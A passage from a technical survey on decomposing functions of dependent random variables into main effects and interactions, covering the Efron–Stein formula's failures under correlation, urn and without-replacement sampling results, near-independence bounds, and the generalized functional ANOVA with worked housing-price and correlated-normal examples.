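Suppose r = 0.5 and a case has x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 2. The output is 0, but someone who knows only x_2 would guess 1, because cases with a high x_2 tend to have a high x_1. This guess gives x_2 a main effect of +1. Once x_1 is also known, x_2 adds no information about the output, and the interaction of −1 cancels the main effect. Users of these terms disagree about whether an explanation should give X_2 credit for the guess.

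The example also shows that whenever two features are dependent, the terms fail to be orthogonal for some function. Let f be any function of X_1 alone. Then f_2 is the conditional mean of f given X_2, minus the mean of f, and f_12 = −f_2. The expected product of f_2 and f_12 is minus the variance of f_2, which is zero only if the conditional mean of f is the same at every value of X_2. If that held for every function of X_1, the features would be independent.

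### What the terms mean under dependence

The term f_S measures how knowing the features in S changes the expected output, beyond the changes already attributed to subsets of S. This includes changes that arise because the features in S carry information about features outside S. A main effect under dependence therefore describes the population as well as the function. In the sum of two normals, the 1 in the coefficient 1 + r comes from the function and the r comes from the population.

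The interaction is easier to read if we rearrange it:

f_12 = (f − m_1) − (m_2 − f_∅).

The right bracket is how far the best guess moves when we learn X_2 on its own, and the left bracket is how far it moves when we learn X_2 after X_1. Take X_1 + X_2 with r = 0.5 and both values equal to 1. Learning x_2 on its own raises the guess from 0 to 1.5, but learning it after x_1 raises the guess only from 1.5 to 2. The interaction is the difference, 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Likewise, learning that a house in the town has four rooms raises the expected price by 84 if we know nothing else, but only by 6, from 394 to 400, if we already know that the house is large. The interaction is therefore 6 − 84 = −78, the value that looked strange beside the model's own behaviour.

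Dependence also works in the other direction and gives main effects to a function that has none. With independent standard normal features, the product X_1 X_2 consists entirely of interaction. With correlation r, the average of the product at a given x_1 is r x_1², and the terms become

f_∅ = r

f_1 = r (x_1² − 1)

f_2 = r (x_2² − 1)

f_12 = x_1 x_2 − r x_1² − r x_2² + r.

At r = 0.5, all three non-constant terms have variance 0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general version, for two normal features with any means and variances and a function with linear and product terms.

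An interaction term can thus come from the shape of the function, from dependence between the features, or from both. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe this as a failure of the conditional-expectation formula to isolate pure interactions. They use corrected terms, each orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of its features.

Even so, we can recover the function's own interaction by comparing several values of the unrepaired term. In the town, the term is +82 for small houses with two rooms, −66 for small houses with four, +30 for large houses with two and −78 for large houses with four. Going from two rooms to four changes it by −148 in small houses and by −108 in large ones. These changes differ by 40, which is how much more two extra rooms add to the price of a large house (60) than to the price of a small one (20). The comparison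 works because everything else in the formula depends on one feature at a time and drops out when we take differences over both. A single value such as −78 does not describe the model by itself. But if f_12 is zero everywhere, f is the sum of the constant and two main effects, so it is additive.

### Failure of the Efron–Stein inequality

The inequality bounds the variance of f from above by V_1 + ... + V_d, where V_i is the expected squared error in guessing f from all the variables except X_i. For X_1 + X_2 with correlation r, knowing X_2 leaves only X_1 uncertain, with conditional variance 1 − r². The same holds for X_2 given X_1, so the sum is 2(1 − r²). The variance of f is 2(1 + r). The sum is therefore 1 − r times the variance, and the inequality fails for every positive correlation. At r = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the variance is 3.

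The V_i can add up to less than the variance because each one contains only the variation that no other feature can supply. Variation that the two features share is missing from both V_1 and V_2, although it contributes a great deal to the variance of the sum. In the town, V is 2,340 for floor area but only 180 for rooms, because the price can be guessed closely from floor area alone. The two add up to 2,520, about 27% of the actual variance of 9,396.

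For negative r, the inequality holds for X_1 + X_2 but fails for X_1 − X_2. It also fails for f = X_1 whenever r is not zero, because V_1 is 1 − r², V_2 is zero and the variance is 1.

Steele's form of the inequality, which uses fresh draws in place of conditional means, has the same problem. If we replace X_1 with a fresh draw from its marginal distribution, half the expected squared change in X_1 + X_2 is 1. Doing the same for X_2 brings the sum to 2, which is more than the 1.5 from conditional means but still less than the variance of 3.

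In *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, Baslingker and Virág (2026) prove that the inequality still holds when each variable depends on its own replacement, as long as different variables are independent and each variable is exchangeable with its replacement. Exchangeable means that swapping the two leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

When observations are dependent, the jackknife can severely underestimate the variance instead of overestimating it. Suppose ten observations each have variance 1, and any two have correlation 0.5. The variance of their average is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. The jackknife estimate depends only on how much the observations differ from one another, so it does not include the variation they share. Its expected value is (1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.05, one eleventh of the true variance. A researcher who leaves out one pupil at a time from a single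 school class would run this risk if classmates resemble one another.

A weaker inequality remains available for many dependent distributions, with a constant in front of the leave-one-out sum:

Var(f) ≤ C × (V_1 + ... + V_d).

*Spectral Independence and Local-to-Global Techniques for Optimal Mixing of Markov Chains* (2023) calls this property approximate tensorization of variance. The name comes from research on algorithms that sample from a complicated distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. Stronger dependence limits how much each redraw can change, so the algorithm takes longer. For variables with two possible values, the property with constant C is equivalent to a bound on how slowly the algorithm converges.

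Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella (2024), in *Entropy contraction of the Gibbs sampler under log-concavity*, derive a constant for a broad class of continuous distributions that includes the normal. For two standard normal variables with correlation r, the constant is 1/(1 − |r|). At r = 0.5 it is 2, and no smaller constant would work, because the expected conditional variances of X_1 + X_2 sum to 1.5 and its variance is 3. At r = 0.9 the constant is 10. In the town, where both features have two values and the correlation is 0.8, it is 5.

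They also show that the constant can be 1 only if the variables are independent. For a function of a single variable, every V_i is zero except that variable's own, which equals the function's variance minus the variance of the part the other variables can predict. If the variables are dependent, that part has positive variance for some such function, so the original inequality, which holds for all functions under independence, fails.

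The constant also grows with the number of features. For d standard normal variables in which every pair has the same positive correlation r, the formula of Ascolani and colleagues gives (1 + (d − 2)r)/(1 − r), and the bound holds with equality for the sum of the variables. With ten variables and r = 0.5, the constant is 10, the leave-one-out sum is 5.5, and the variance of the sum of the variables is 55.

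### Identical features

As r approaches 1, the two features become identical. The main effects of X_1 + X_2 approach 2x_1 and 2x_2, and the interaction approaches −(x_1 + x_2). In the limit, both features equal the same value x, and the terms are 2x, 2x and −2x. Each term has variance 4, for a total of 12, while the variance of f is 4. The leave-one-out sum is zero because either feature alone determines the output, so no constant multiple of that sum can bound the variance of f. The factor 1/(1 − |r|) therefore grows without limit as r approaches 1.

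When x_1 = x_2, the terms no longer depend on how the function uses its inputs. The functions x_1 + x_2, 2x_1 and 2x_2 give the same output in every case that can occur, so they have the same conditional means and the same terms. Owen and Prieur construct an extreme example, f = 10^6 x_1 + x_2 with x_1 = 10^6 x_2. The first feature has a much larger coefficient and spread, but either feature alone determines f, so both main effects equal f minus its mean, and the interaction is the negative of that.

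A dataset can contain such a pair by accident, for example if it records floor area in both square metres and square feet. If the model uses only the square metres, the formula still gives each column the full effect of floor area, and the interaction term subtracts that effect once.

The cancellation grows with the number of copies. With d copies of one feature, every conditional mean except the constant equals f, so every term of the Efron–Stein formula except the constant is f minus its mean, with a plus sign for sets of odd size and a minus sign for sets of even size. Ten copies produce 512 positive terms and 511 negative ones. The terms add up to f minus its mean, but their variances add up to 1,023 times the variance of f. Il Idrissi and colleagues exclude exact copies from their own decomposition by assumption, since no condition on the terms can determine which of two identical columns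 an effect belongs to.

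## 1990–2021: Dependence that keeps the terms orthogonal

Identical columns are the extreme case of dependence, but milder forms can leave the decomposition nearly intact. Statisticians found that a rescaled formula gives orthogonal terms in many cases where the order of the observations carries no information, as with names drawn from a hat. Computer scientists showed that the 1981 formula gives almost orthogonal terms when the variables are almost independent.

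### Drawing without replacement

If a pollster draws n people from a town of N and never picks the same person twice, the draws are dependent. Zhao and Chen (1990), in *Normal approximation for finite-population U-statistics*, studied Hoeffding's averages over subsets for such samples and proved that they are approximately normal when the sample and the population are both large. Bloznelis and Götze (2001), in *Orthogonal decomposition of finite population statistics and its applications to distributional asymptotics*, extended the decomposition to every symmetric statistic, meaning any statistic that doesn't depend on the order of the draws.

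The result looks like the independent case:

T = E[T] + sum over i of g_1(X_i) + sum over pairs of g_2(X_i, X_j) + ...

One function g_k serves every group of k draws, and it averages to zero when we know all but one of its arguments. Only one set of functions meets this condition. What changes is the scale of the terms. Bloznelis and Götze (2002), in *An Edgeworth expansion for symmetric finite population statistics*, give the main effect as

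g_1(X_i) = (N − 1)/(N − n) × (E[T | X_i] − E[T]).

The expression in the right-hand bracket is the main effect of the Efron–Stein formula. To see where the factor comes from, suppose we learn the first draw, X_1. The function g_1 adds up to zero over the whole population, so over the N − 1 people who remain it adds up to −g_1(X_1). Each of the other n − 1 draws therefore contributes −g_1(X_1)/(N − 1) on average. The higher terms average to zero, and what remains is

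E[T | X_1] − E[T] = g_1(X_1) × (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1)) = g_1(X_1) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

The conditional mean thus understates the effect of one draw because the other draws partly offset it, and the factor corrects for this. For a sample of 100 from a population of 1,000, the factor is 999/900, or 1.11.

### Two draws from three numbers

Draw two numbers without replacement from −1, 0 and 1, and let the statistic be their product, X_1X_2. It looks like a pure interaction. But only three pairs can occur, and in each of them

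X_1X_2 = 1 − X_1² − X_2².

If the draws are −1 and 1, both sides are −1, and if one of them is 0, both sides are 0, so the statistic is additive for every possible pair of draws.

The Efron–Stein formula does not recover this. The mean of the product is −1/3. If the first draw is 0, the product is certainly 0. If it is 1 or −1, the second draw is equally likely to be 0 or the opposite number, and the product averages −1/2. So m_1 = −x_1²/2, and the terms are

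f_1 = 1/3 − x_1²/2

f_2 = 1/3 − x_2²/2

f_12 = 2/3 − (x_1² + x_2²)/2.

The interaction equals f_1 + f_2, so the formula assigns half of the additive effect to it. With N = 3 and n = 2, the factor (N − 1)/(N − n) is 2. Doubling the main effects gives g_1(x) = 2/3 − x² and makes the interaction zero.

| Draws | Product | Constant | Main effects, 1981 formula | Interaction, 1981 formula | Main effects, rescaled | Interaction, rescaled |
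|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 0 and either other number | 0 | −1/3 | +1/6 | +1/6 | +1/3 | 0 |

Bloznelis and Götze proved that when the sample takes more than half of the population, all terms of order higher than N − n are zero, because the N − n members left behind fully determine the sample. In the example, one number stays in the hat and the product is that number's square minus 1, so the interaction had to be zero.

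A larger population can leave room for a real interaction. Draw two numbers from −2, −1, 1 and 2 and take the product again. The factor is now 3/2, and the terms are

g_1(x) = 5/4 − x²/2

g_2(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)²/2 − 5/3,

with a constant of −5/6. If the first draw is 2, the second is −2, −1 or 1, and g_2 takes the values −5/3, −7/6 and 17/6, which average to zero. The main effects together have variance 0.75 and the interaction has variance 4.06. These add up to 4.81, the variance of the product. With the 1981 formula a third of the additive part moves into the interaction, and the two variances add up to only 4.47. For two draws the misplaced share is 1/(N − 1), so it fades quickly as the population grows.

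The variances add between orders but not between single draws, because the main effects g_1(X_1) and g_1(X_2) have a correlation of −1/(N − 1), which is −1/2 in the population of three. An analyst can therefore say how much of the variance comes from single draws and how much from pairs, but the first draw's share overlaps with the second's. This matters little for a symmetric statistic, since all draws play the same role.

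### Weak independence

Sampling without replacement produces exchangeable observations, whose joint distribution stays the same in any order. Peccati (2004), in *Hoeffding-ANOVA decompositions for symmetric statistics of exchangeable observations*, asked which other exchangeable sequences allow such a decomposition. He calls a sequence Hoeffding decomposable if, for every sample size, the sum of a function over groups of k observations is orthogonal to every symmetric statistic built from smaller groups exactly when the function averages to zero given all but one of its arguments.

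These properties can come apart because of observations outside the group. Take three observations and a symmetric function φ(X_1, X_2) that averages to zero given X_1, and so also given X_2. For the sum of φ over all three pairs to be orthogonal to every sum of main effects, φ(X_1, X_2) must also average to zero given X_3. Independence guarantees this, since X_3 then carries no information about the pair. Peccati's condition, weak independence, demands the same conclusion without independence:

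if E[φ(X_1, X_2) | X_1] = 0, then E[φ(X_1, X_2) | X_3] = 0,

together with corresponding statements for larger groups. He proved that an exchangeable sequence is Hoeffding decomposable if and only if it is weakly independent.

Draws without replacement pass the test. Suppose φ sums to zero over all possible partners of any given member. Then it also sums to zero over all pairs. Knowing X_3 rules out the pairs that contain it, and φ sums to zero over those, so φ must also sum to zero over the pairs that remain.

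Peccati also gives a family of sequences that fail. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be picked at random between 0 and 1/2. Let φ be 1 if two tosses differ, −2 if both are heads and −2/7 if both are tails. After a first toss of heads, the chance of a second head is 1/3, so φ averages (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0. It also averages zero after a first toss of tails. But the average of φ over the first two tosses is 1/28 if a third toss comes up heads and −1/84 if it comes up tails, because the third toss gives information about the coin and therefore about the first two tosses. If the chance of heads is instead picked between 0 and 1, this dependence on the third toss disappears.

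### Urns

That last case belongs to a family that Peccati treats as one. An urn holds a balls of various colours. Someone draws a ball, puts it back together with c more of the same colour, and repeats. With c = 0 the draws are independent. With c = −1 the ball does not return, which is sampling without replacement. With positive c the process is a Pólya urn, in which a colour becomes more likely each time it appears. All these sequences are exchangeable and weakly independent, and for a sample of n draws the main effect of the Efron–Stein formula needs the factor

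(a + c)/(a + cn).

For c = −1 this is the factor of Bloznelis and Götze. For positive c it is less than 1, because each draw makes later draws of the same colour more likely, and the conditional mean therefore exaggerates its effect. For example, suppose the urn starts with one red and one black ball, one ball is added each time, and the statistic is the number of reds in two draws. The main effect in the 1981 formula is then 4/3 of the true one, so the factor is 3/4, and applying it removes the spurious interaction. The factors for higher terms are more complicated, but for a given sample size they too depend only on the ratio of c to a, not on the colours in the urn or the statistic.

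In *Hoeffding Decompositions and Two-Colour Urn Sequences*, El-Dakkak and Peccati (2006) proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, other than one in which every observation repeats the first, is Hoeffding decomposable only if its members are independent or it is a Pólya sequence. Every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random, and in a Pólya sequence that bias follows a beta distribution. Suppose, for example, that one of two groups is chosen at random to supply every answer in a sequence, and that one group says yes 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. The sequence is not decomposable, because the bias can take only two values and so does not follow a beta distribution.

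The proof is feasible because the variables take only two values. For each group size, the functions that average to zero given all but one argument are therefore all multiples of a single function. Testing that function shows what condition the sequence must satisfy.

The result no longer holds with three or more values. El-Dakkak, Peccati and Prünster (2012), in *Exchangeable Hoeffding decompositions over finite sets*, found a counterexample in an urn that Hill, Lane and Sudderth had described in 1987. The urn starts with one red, one black and one green ball. Each ball drawn is returned along with a new one, which is red if the drawn ball was red, and otherwise black or green according to a fair coin toss. The sequence of added colours is neither independent nor a Pólya sequence, yet it is Hoeffding decomposable. The construction combines the two known types, since whether the new ball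 is red follows a Pólya urn and the choice between black and green is an independent coin toss. El-Dakkak and colleagues generalised it to any number of values from three upwards.

### Why the columns of a table seldom qualify

All these theorems are about symmetric statistics. A model that predicts house prices is not symmetric, since exchanging the floor area with the number of rooms changes the predicted price, and the two features are not exchangeable either. The rescaling also does not carry over to functions that treat their arguments differently. If X_1 and X_2 are again two draws from −1, 0 and 1, but the function is X_1 alone, the 1981 formula gives main effects of x_1 and −x_2/2. Doubling them, as for the product, gives a sum of 2x_1 − x_2, so the interaction has to be x_2 − x_1, even though the function uses only one variable.

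Some tables do contain interchangeable features, for example three blood-pressure readings from the same patient, and a model may treat them alike. Even these can fail Peccati's test. Suppose the readings are standard normal variables and every pair has correlation 0.5. The function

φ(x_1, x_2) = x_1² + x_2² − 2.5x_1x_2 − 0.75

averages to zero given either argument, but given a third reading x_3 its average is (1 − x_3²)/8. The most familiar model of repeated measurements is therefore not weakly independent.

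The theory applies much better to the rows of a table than to its columns. If an analyst draws 100 customers at random from a file of 1,000, an average prediction or a correlation computed from them is a symmetric statistic of draws without replacement. For such statistics, Bloznelis and Götze proved a version of the Efron–Stein inequality and showed that the jackknife estimate of variance is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value in large samples. The customers may have any number of correlated features, because each customer counts as one observation.

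### Nearly independent variables

Gur and colleagues placed no symmetry condition on the function and required only that the variables be close to independent. They were interested in high-dimensional expanders, which are sparse lists of allowed combinations of values. For three variables with a thousand values each, such a list may contain only a tiny fraction of the billion possible combinations. Yet the values in a combination picked at random from a good expander behave almost as if they were independent.

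To make "almost" precise, they start with two variables. A pair is ε-pseudorandom if, for every function u of X_1 and every function v of X_2,

|E[u(X_1) v(X_2)] − E[u(X_1)] E[v(X_2)]| ≤ ε × √(Var(u(X_1)) Var(v(X_2))).

A distribution of k variables is an ε-product if, for every pair of variables, no function of one has a correlation above ε with any function of the other, and this remains true after we fix any of the other variables at any values they can jointly take. For two jointly normal variables, the smallest possible ε is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation.

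The clause about fixing other variables matters because pairwise correlations can miss the dependence. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X_3 be their product. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But once we fix X_1, X_2 and X_3 determine each other, so ε is 1. For the function f = X_3, the Efron–Stein formula gives a main effect x_3, an interaction x_1x_2, which equals x_3, and a three-way interaction −x_3.

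They derive a bound for groups from the condition on pairs. If S and T are disjoint sets of variables, the variables in T can predict at most a share |S||T|ε² of the variance of any function of the variables in S. With three variables in each set and ε = 0.1, the bound is 9 percent.

The decomposition itself uses the 1981 formula unchanged, so the terms add up exactly. The rule for repeated averages, which is exact under independence, holds here with an error at most proportional to ε. The cancellations in the proof of orthogonality therefore hold up to a small error, and for two different sets S and T

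E[f_S f_T] ≤ 2^(2|S| + 2|T|) × ε × E[f²].

The variance of f is therefore close to the sum of the variances of its terms if ε is much smaller than 1/k.

The constants are large. The bound is 16ε for two main effects and 64ε for a main effect and a pair interaction. The bounds for all pairs of sets add up to at most 25^k × ε, which is 625ε with two variables. The actual error can be much smaller. For the sum of two standard normal variables with correlation 0.1, the variances of the three terms add up to 1.11 times the variance of the sum. With correlation 0.01, they add up to about 1.01 times. The theorem is useful for proofs in which k is fixed and ε shrinks towards zero, but it does not give an analyst an error margin for a particular table.

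### Truncated functions

Even when the terms are nearly orthogonal, some operations that are routine for independent variables stop working. One is truncation, which keeps only the terms of order d or lower. For independent variables, the truncated function has no terms above order d and is the best approximation to f among such functions. Neither property is guaranteed in an ε-product.

The sum of two normals with correlation 0.1 shows why. Its main effects are 1.1x_1 and 1.1x_2, and its interaction is −0.1(x_1 + x_2). Dropping the interaction leaves the truncated function 1.1(x_1 + x_2), but applying the formula to this function produces an interaction again, −0.11(x_1 + x_2). The truncated function is also 10 percent steeper than the best additive approximation, which is x_1 + x_2 itself.

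This was a serious obstacle for Gur and colleagues, who wanted to show that a function with only low-order terms cannot concentrate its large values on a few rare inputs, as long as no small group of variables has too much influence. For independent variables, the proof fixes some variables, which lowers the order of the terms that contain them, and then repeats the argument on the simpler function. In an ε-product, fixing variables need not lower the order. The researchers also needed to control fourth powers, but closeness to independence controls only squares.

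They replaced the exact formula with an approximate Efron–Stein decomposition, a collection of terms that behaves like the original up to a small error. If we keep only some of its terms, these form an approximate decomposition of their own sum, so truncation is valid again. A function has many approximate decompositions, but they proved that moving between them introduces only a small error in the fourth power.

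If the features in a table are only weakly dependent, the result gives reason to expect that the 1981 formula will produce almost the same terms as it would under independence, and that the variances will almost add up. The condition is hard to verify because it must hold for every set of variables one might fix, at each of their possible values, and a dataset of ordinary size has few or no cases for most of these combinations. It is easier to rule out, because ε can never be smaller than the largest correlation in the table. For the Berlin flats, size and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.81, so the bounds give no useful information.

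## 1994–2025: Terms defined by an orthogonality condition

The Efron–Stein formula specifies how to compute each term, and the terms' properties follow from it. For features as dependent as floor area and number of rooms, statisticians instead chose a property first and looked for terms that have it. They decided that an interaction should contain nothing that a smaller group of its features could explain. These terms no longer have a ready formula and have to be found by solving equations.

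### Hierarchical orthogonality

The requirement is that f_S be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of the features in S:

E[f_S(X_S) g(X_T)] = 0 for every T strictly inside S and every function g of finite variance.

Hierarchical orthogonality requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of any strict subset of its features. A main effect therefore only needs a mean of zero, because the only strict subset of a single feature is the empty set. An interaction between two features must be orthogonal to every function of either feature alone.

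Rahman (2014), in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, starts from a condition that is easier to check. Each term must average to zero over any one of its features, using that feature's conditional distribution given the others in the term. Under independence, that conditional distribution is the feature's own distribution. Hierarchical orthogonality follows by the same step that gave orthogonality under independence, averaging the product f_S g over a feature in S but not in T.

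The argument works only when one set lies inside the other. For the terms f_12 and f_23, averaging over X_1 requires holding X_3 fixed as well as X_2. X_3 may carry information about X_1, so the average of f_12 need not be zero. With three features there are 21 pairs of non-constant terms. Hierarchical orthogonality covers 12 of them, and the other nine, including every pair of main effects, need not be orthogonal.

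### Stone, Huang and Hooker

The condition was first used in estimation. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied how fast one can learn an unknown function from n observations by approximating it with a sum of terms in at most d variables each. Under suitable conditions the error shrinks like n^(−p/(2p + d)), where p measures the smoothness of the terms. The total number of variables does not appear in the exponent. With p = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as many observations for main effects alone (d = 1), 8 times as many for pairs (d = 2), and 128 times as many for terms of ten variables (d = 10).

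Stone wanted to estimate each term as well as their sum, so the function had to determine the terms even when the variables were dependent. According to Ferrere and colleagues, Stone's framework already includes hierarchical orthogonality, and Huang made it explicit in 1998.

Giles Hooker applied the idea in 2007 to functions that someone already has and wants to understand. Hooker posed it as a least-squares problem: among all collections of functions g_S that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, find the one that minimises

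E[(f(X) − sum over S of g_S(X_S))²].

If the sum runs over all sets of features, the minimum is zero and the constraint alone determines the terms. If the sum includes only sets of up to two features, the solution is the best approximation to f of that form. Hooker called the result the generalized functional ANOVA.

Hooker also needed the data to satisfy grid closure, which means that changing any single feature of a possible case can produce another possible case. Two identical columns violate this condition because changing only one of them produces a case that cannot occur.

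### The town with dependent features

With two features the terms come from two equations, which Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, use to compute them. Take the conditional mean of f given X_1. The interaction averages to zero, and what remains is

m_1 − f_∅ = f_1 + E[f_2 | X_1].

In the same way,

m_2 − f_∅ = f_2 + E[f_1 | X_2].

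The left-hand sides are the main effects of the Efron–Stein formula. Each is the sum of a feature's own term and the expected value of the other feature's term given that feature. The generalized functional ANOVA removes this expected value.

In the town, let the floor-area term be +a for large houses and −a for small ones, and the rooms term +b for four rooms and −b for two. Nine in ten large houses have four rooms, so the rooms term averages 0.9b − 0.1b = 0.8b among them. The conditional means give

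a + 0.8b = 96

b + 0.8a = 84,

and the solution is a = 80 and b = 20.

| House | Price | Constant | Floor area | Rooms | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m², 2 rooms | 200 | 298 | −80 | −20 | +2 |
| 60 m², 4 rooms | 220 | 298 | −80 | +20 | −18 |
| 120 m², 2 rooms | 340 | 298 | +80 | −20 | −18 |
| 120 m², 4 rooms | 400 | 298 | +80 | +20 | +2 |

The interaction averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 = 0 among large houses, as the orthogonality condition requires. For a large house with four rooms, the rooms term is now +20 instead of the +84 given by the Efron–Stein formula, and the interaction is +2 instead of −78.

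The disadvantage is that partial sums can no longer be read as predictions. The best guess from floor area alone is still the conditional mean. For a large house, that is 394, while the constant and the floor-area term add up to 378. The difference of 16 is 0.8 × 20, the part of the rooms term that floor area predicts.

### Additive functions and unused features

For f = X_1 + X_2 with correlated standard normal features, the Efron–Stein formula produced main effects that were too steep and an interaction that offset the excess. The functions x_1, x_2 and 0 sum to f and satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. If only one decomposition does so, they are the terms of the generalized functional ANOVA, whatever the correlation. The same holds for any sum of functions of single features, so this decomposition meets the requirement that led Iwasawa and Matsumori to reject the 1981 formula.

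Every term that involves a feature f does not use is zero, because we can decompose f over the features it uses, set all other terms to zero, and still satisfy the orthogonality condition for the full list of features. For f = X_1, the term for X_2 is zero, whereas the Efron–Stein formula gave r x_2 and cancelled it in the interaction. The decomposition therefore cannot give an unused feature, such as a defendant's race, the indirect credit that Mase and colleagues want a method to be able to give.

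### The product of two correlated normals

A product behaves differently. Suppose f = X_1 X_2, where both features are standard normal with correlation r. The Efron–Stein main effects, which form the left-hand sides of the two equations, are r(x_1² − 1) and r(x_2² − 1). This suggests that the new main effects have the form k(x_1² − 1) and k(x_2² − 1).

We need the average of the second one given x_1. Given x_1, the feature X_2 has mean r x_1 and variance 1 − r², so X_2² averages r²x_1² + 1 − r², and X_2² − 1 averages r²(x_1² − 1). The first equation becomes

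r(x_1² − 1) = k(x_1² − 1) + k r²(x_1² − 1).

Dividing by x_1² − 1 gives r = k(1 + r²), and therefore

k = r/(1 + r²).

By symmetry, the second equation gives the same k. At r = 0.5, k is 0.4, whereas the Efron–Stein formula gives 0.5. The interaction is the remainder, x_1 x_2 − 0.4x_1² − 0.4x_2² + 0.3. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, report the same coefficient in a more general formula, which covers normal features with any means and variances and a function that also has linear terms.

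| Correlation r | Coefficient, Efron–Stein formula | Coefficient, hierarchical orthogonality | Interaction's share of the variance under hierarchical orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.497 | 1.1% |

The main effects contain squares even though the function does not. When the correlation is positive, an extreme x_1 tends to come with an x_2 of the same sign, so the product tends to be large, and a function of x_1 alone can explain part of that. As r approaches 1, the product approaches the square of a single variable, each main effect approaches half of that square, and the interaction disappears.

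So these terms still describe the population as well as the function. In the town, the main effects of 80 and 20 are the same as they would be if all types of house were equally common. This is because each feature splits the houses in half, so the product of the two ±1 labels has the same average among large houses as among small ones. With normally distributed features, the main effects no longer match in this way.

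### Angles and uniqueness

All of this assumes that only one set of terms satisfies the condition, and the argument for that is geometric. We can picture a random variable with mean zero as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The correlation between two such variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so orthogonal variables are at right angles. The functions of X_1 with mean zero form one space of arrows, and those of X_2 form another. The angle between the two spaces is the smallest angle between an arrow in one and an arrow in the other. Its cosine c is the largest correlation between a function of X_1 and a function of X_2, which is the smallest ε that Gur and colleagues could use for the pair. For two normal features, c is |r|. In the town, c is 0.8, which gives an angle of 37 degrees.

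Suppose two sets of terms both satisfy hierarchical orthogonality and add up to f. Subtract one set from the other. The constants agree, since both equal the mean, and the remaining differences satisfy h_1 + h_2 + h_12 = 0. The difference h_12 is orthogonal to h_1 and h_2, so multiplying the equation by h_12 and averaging gives E[h_12²] = 0. Hence h_12 is zero, and h_1 + h_2 = 0. But the correlation between h_1 and h_2 is at least −c, so

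Var(h_1 + h_2) ≥ (1 − c)(Var(h_1) + Var(h_2)).

If c is below 1, the left side is zero only if both differences are zero. If X_1 determines a function of X_2 exactly, c is 1, and one can move that function from one main effect to the other without changing the sum.

The inequality also limits how unstable the terms can be. At r = 0.9, X_1 − X_2 has variance 0.2, while its two main effects have variance 1 each. Their variances sum to ten times the variance of X_1 − X_2, the most the inequality allows. When the spaces are nearly parallel, large terms can nearly cancel, and a small change in f can change them a lot.

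The angle also determines how fast the calculation converges. Chastaing and colleagues solve the two equations alternately, each time using the latest value of the other term. In the town example, a starts at 96, which gives b = 84 − 0.8 × 96 = 7.2, then a = 90.24, and the values converge to a = 80 and b = 20. Each round multiplies the error in a by c² = 0.64, so it falls from 16 to 10.24 to 6.55. With c = 0.99, halving the error would take about 34 rounds.

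### How much dependence the decomposition tolerates

The decomposition must also exist, and for features with infinitely many values this takes an extra assumption about the distribution. The early results assume a density that stays between two positive constants on a box of possible values. Every combination in the box must then occur with some minimum frequency, including 30 m² flats with ten rooms.

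Chastaing and colleagues replaced this with a weaker condition. There must be a constant M above zero such that, for every way of splitting the features into two blocks, the joint density is at least M times what it would be if the blocks were independent. In the town, each kind of house would make up 25 percent under independence, and the rarest kinds make up 5 percent, so M = 0.2 works.

Correlated normal features fail this condition for every M. At r = 0.5, the combination (2, −2) has about 2 percent of the density it would have under independence, and (3, −3) has about 0.014 percent. The ratio keeps falling towards zero as the values move further apart. The condition does hold if a fixed share of the population has independent normal features and the correlated normals in the rest have no larger variances.

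But the condition is stronger than necessary, since we have just decomposed X_1 X_2 for correlated normals. Genyuan Li and Herschel Rabitz, who worked on models of chemical systems, had derived the terms from a similar averaging condition in *General formulation of HDMR component functions with independent and correlated variables* (2012). HDMR (high dimensional model representation) is another name for the same kind of decomposition. Their worked example has three correlated normal variables.

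Il Idrissi and colleagues, whose article first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025, make two assumptions and do not require a density.

One condition is non-perfect functional dependence, which requires that any information two sets of features share come from the features they have in common. So a set of features can determine another set only if it contains that set. A table that lists ground-floor area, upper-floor area and total area breaks this rule, even if no single column determines another.

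The other assumption, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, extends the argument about angles to any number of features. Sets of features can now overlap. For example, functions of X_2 alone belong to both the space for {1, 2} and the space for {2, 3}, so the smallest angle between those spaces is zero. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore use Friedrichs' angle, which leaves out the shared functions. They form a matrix with one row and one column for each set of features, with 1 on the diagonal and minus the cosine of the angle elsewhere, and require it to be positive definite. This means that if each entry is multiplied by the weights of its row and column, the sum is positive for any weights that are not all zero. When the weights are the standard deviations of the terms, this sum is a lower bound on the variance of the terms' total, so the terms cannot cancel each other completely.

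For two features, the matrix condition reduces to c < 1. This covers correlated normals and the two draws without replacement from −1, 0 and 1, which fail the density condition because the same number can't come up twice. A function of one draw has a correlation of at most 1/2 with any function of the other, so the decomposition is unique. For the product of the draws, the decomposition gives the main effects 2/3 − x² and no interaction, as the rescaling of Bloznelis and Götze did. For a function of only the first draw, where the rescaling failed, the decomposition gives that draw the whole effect.

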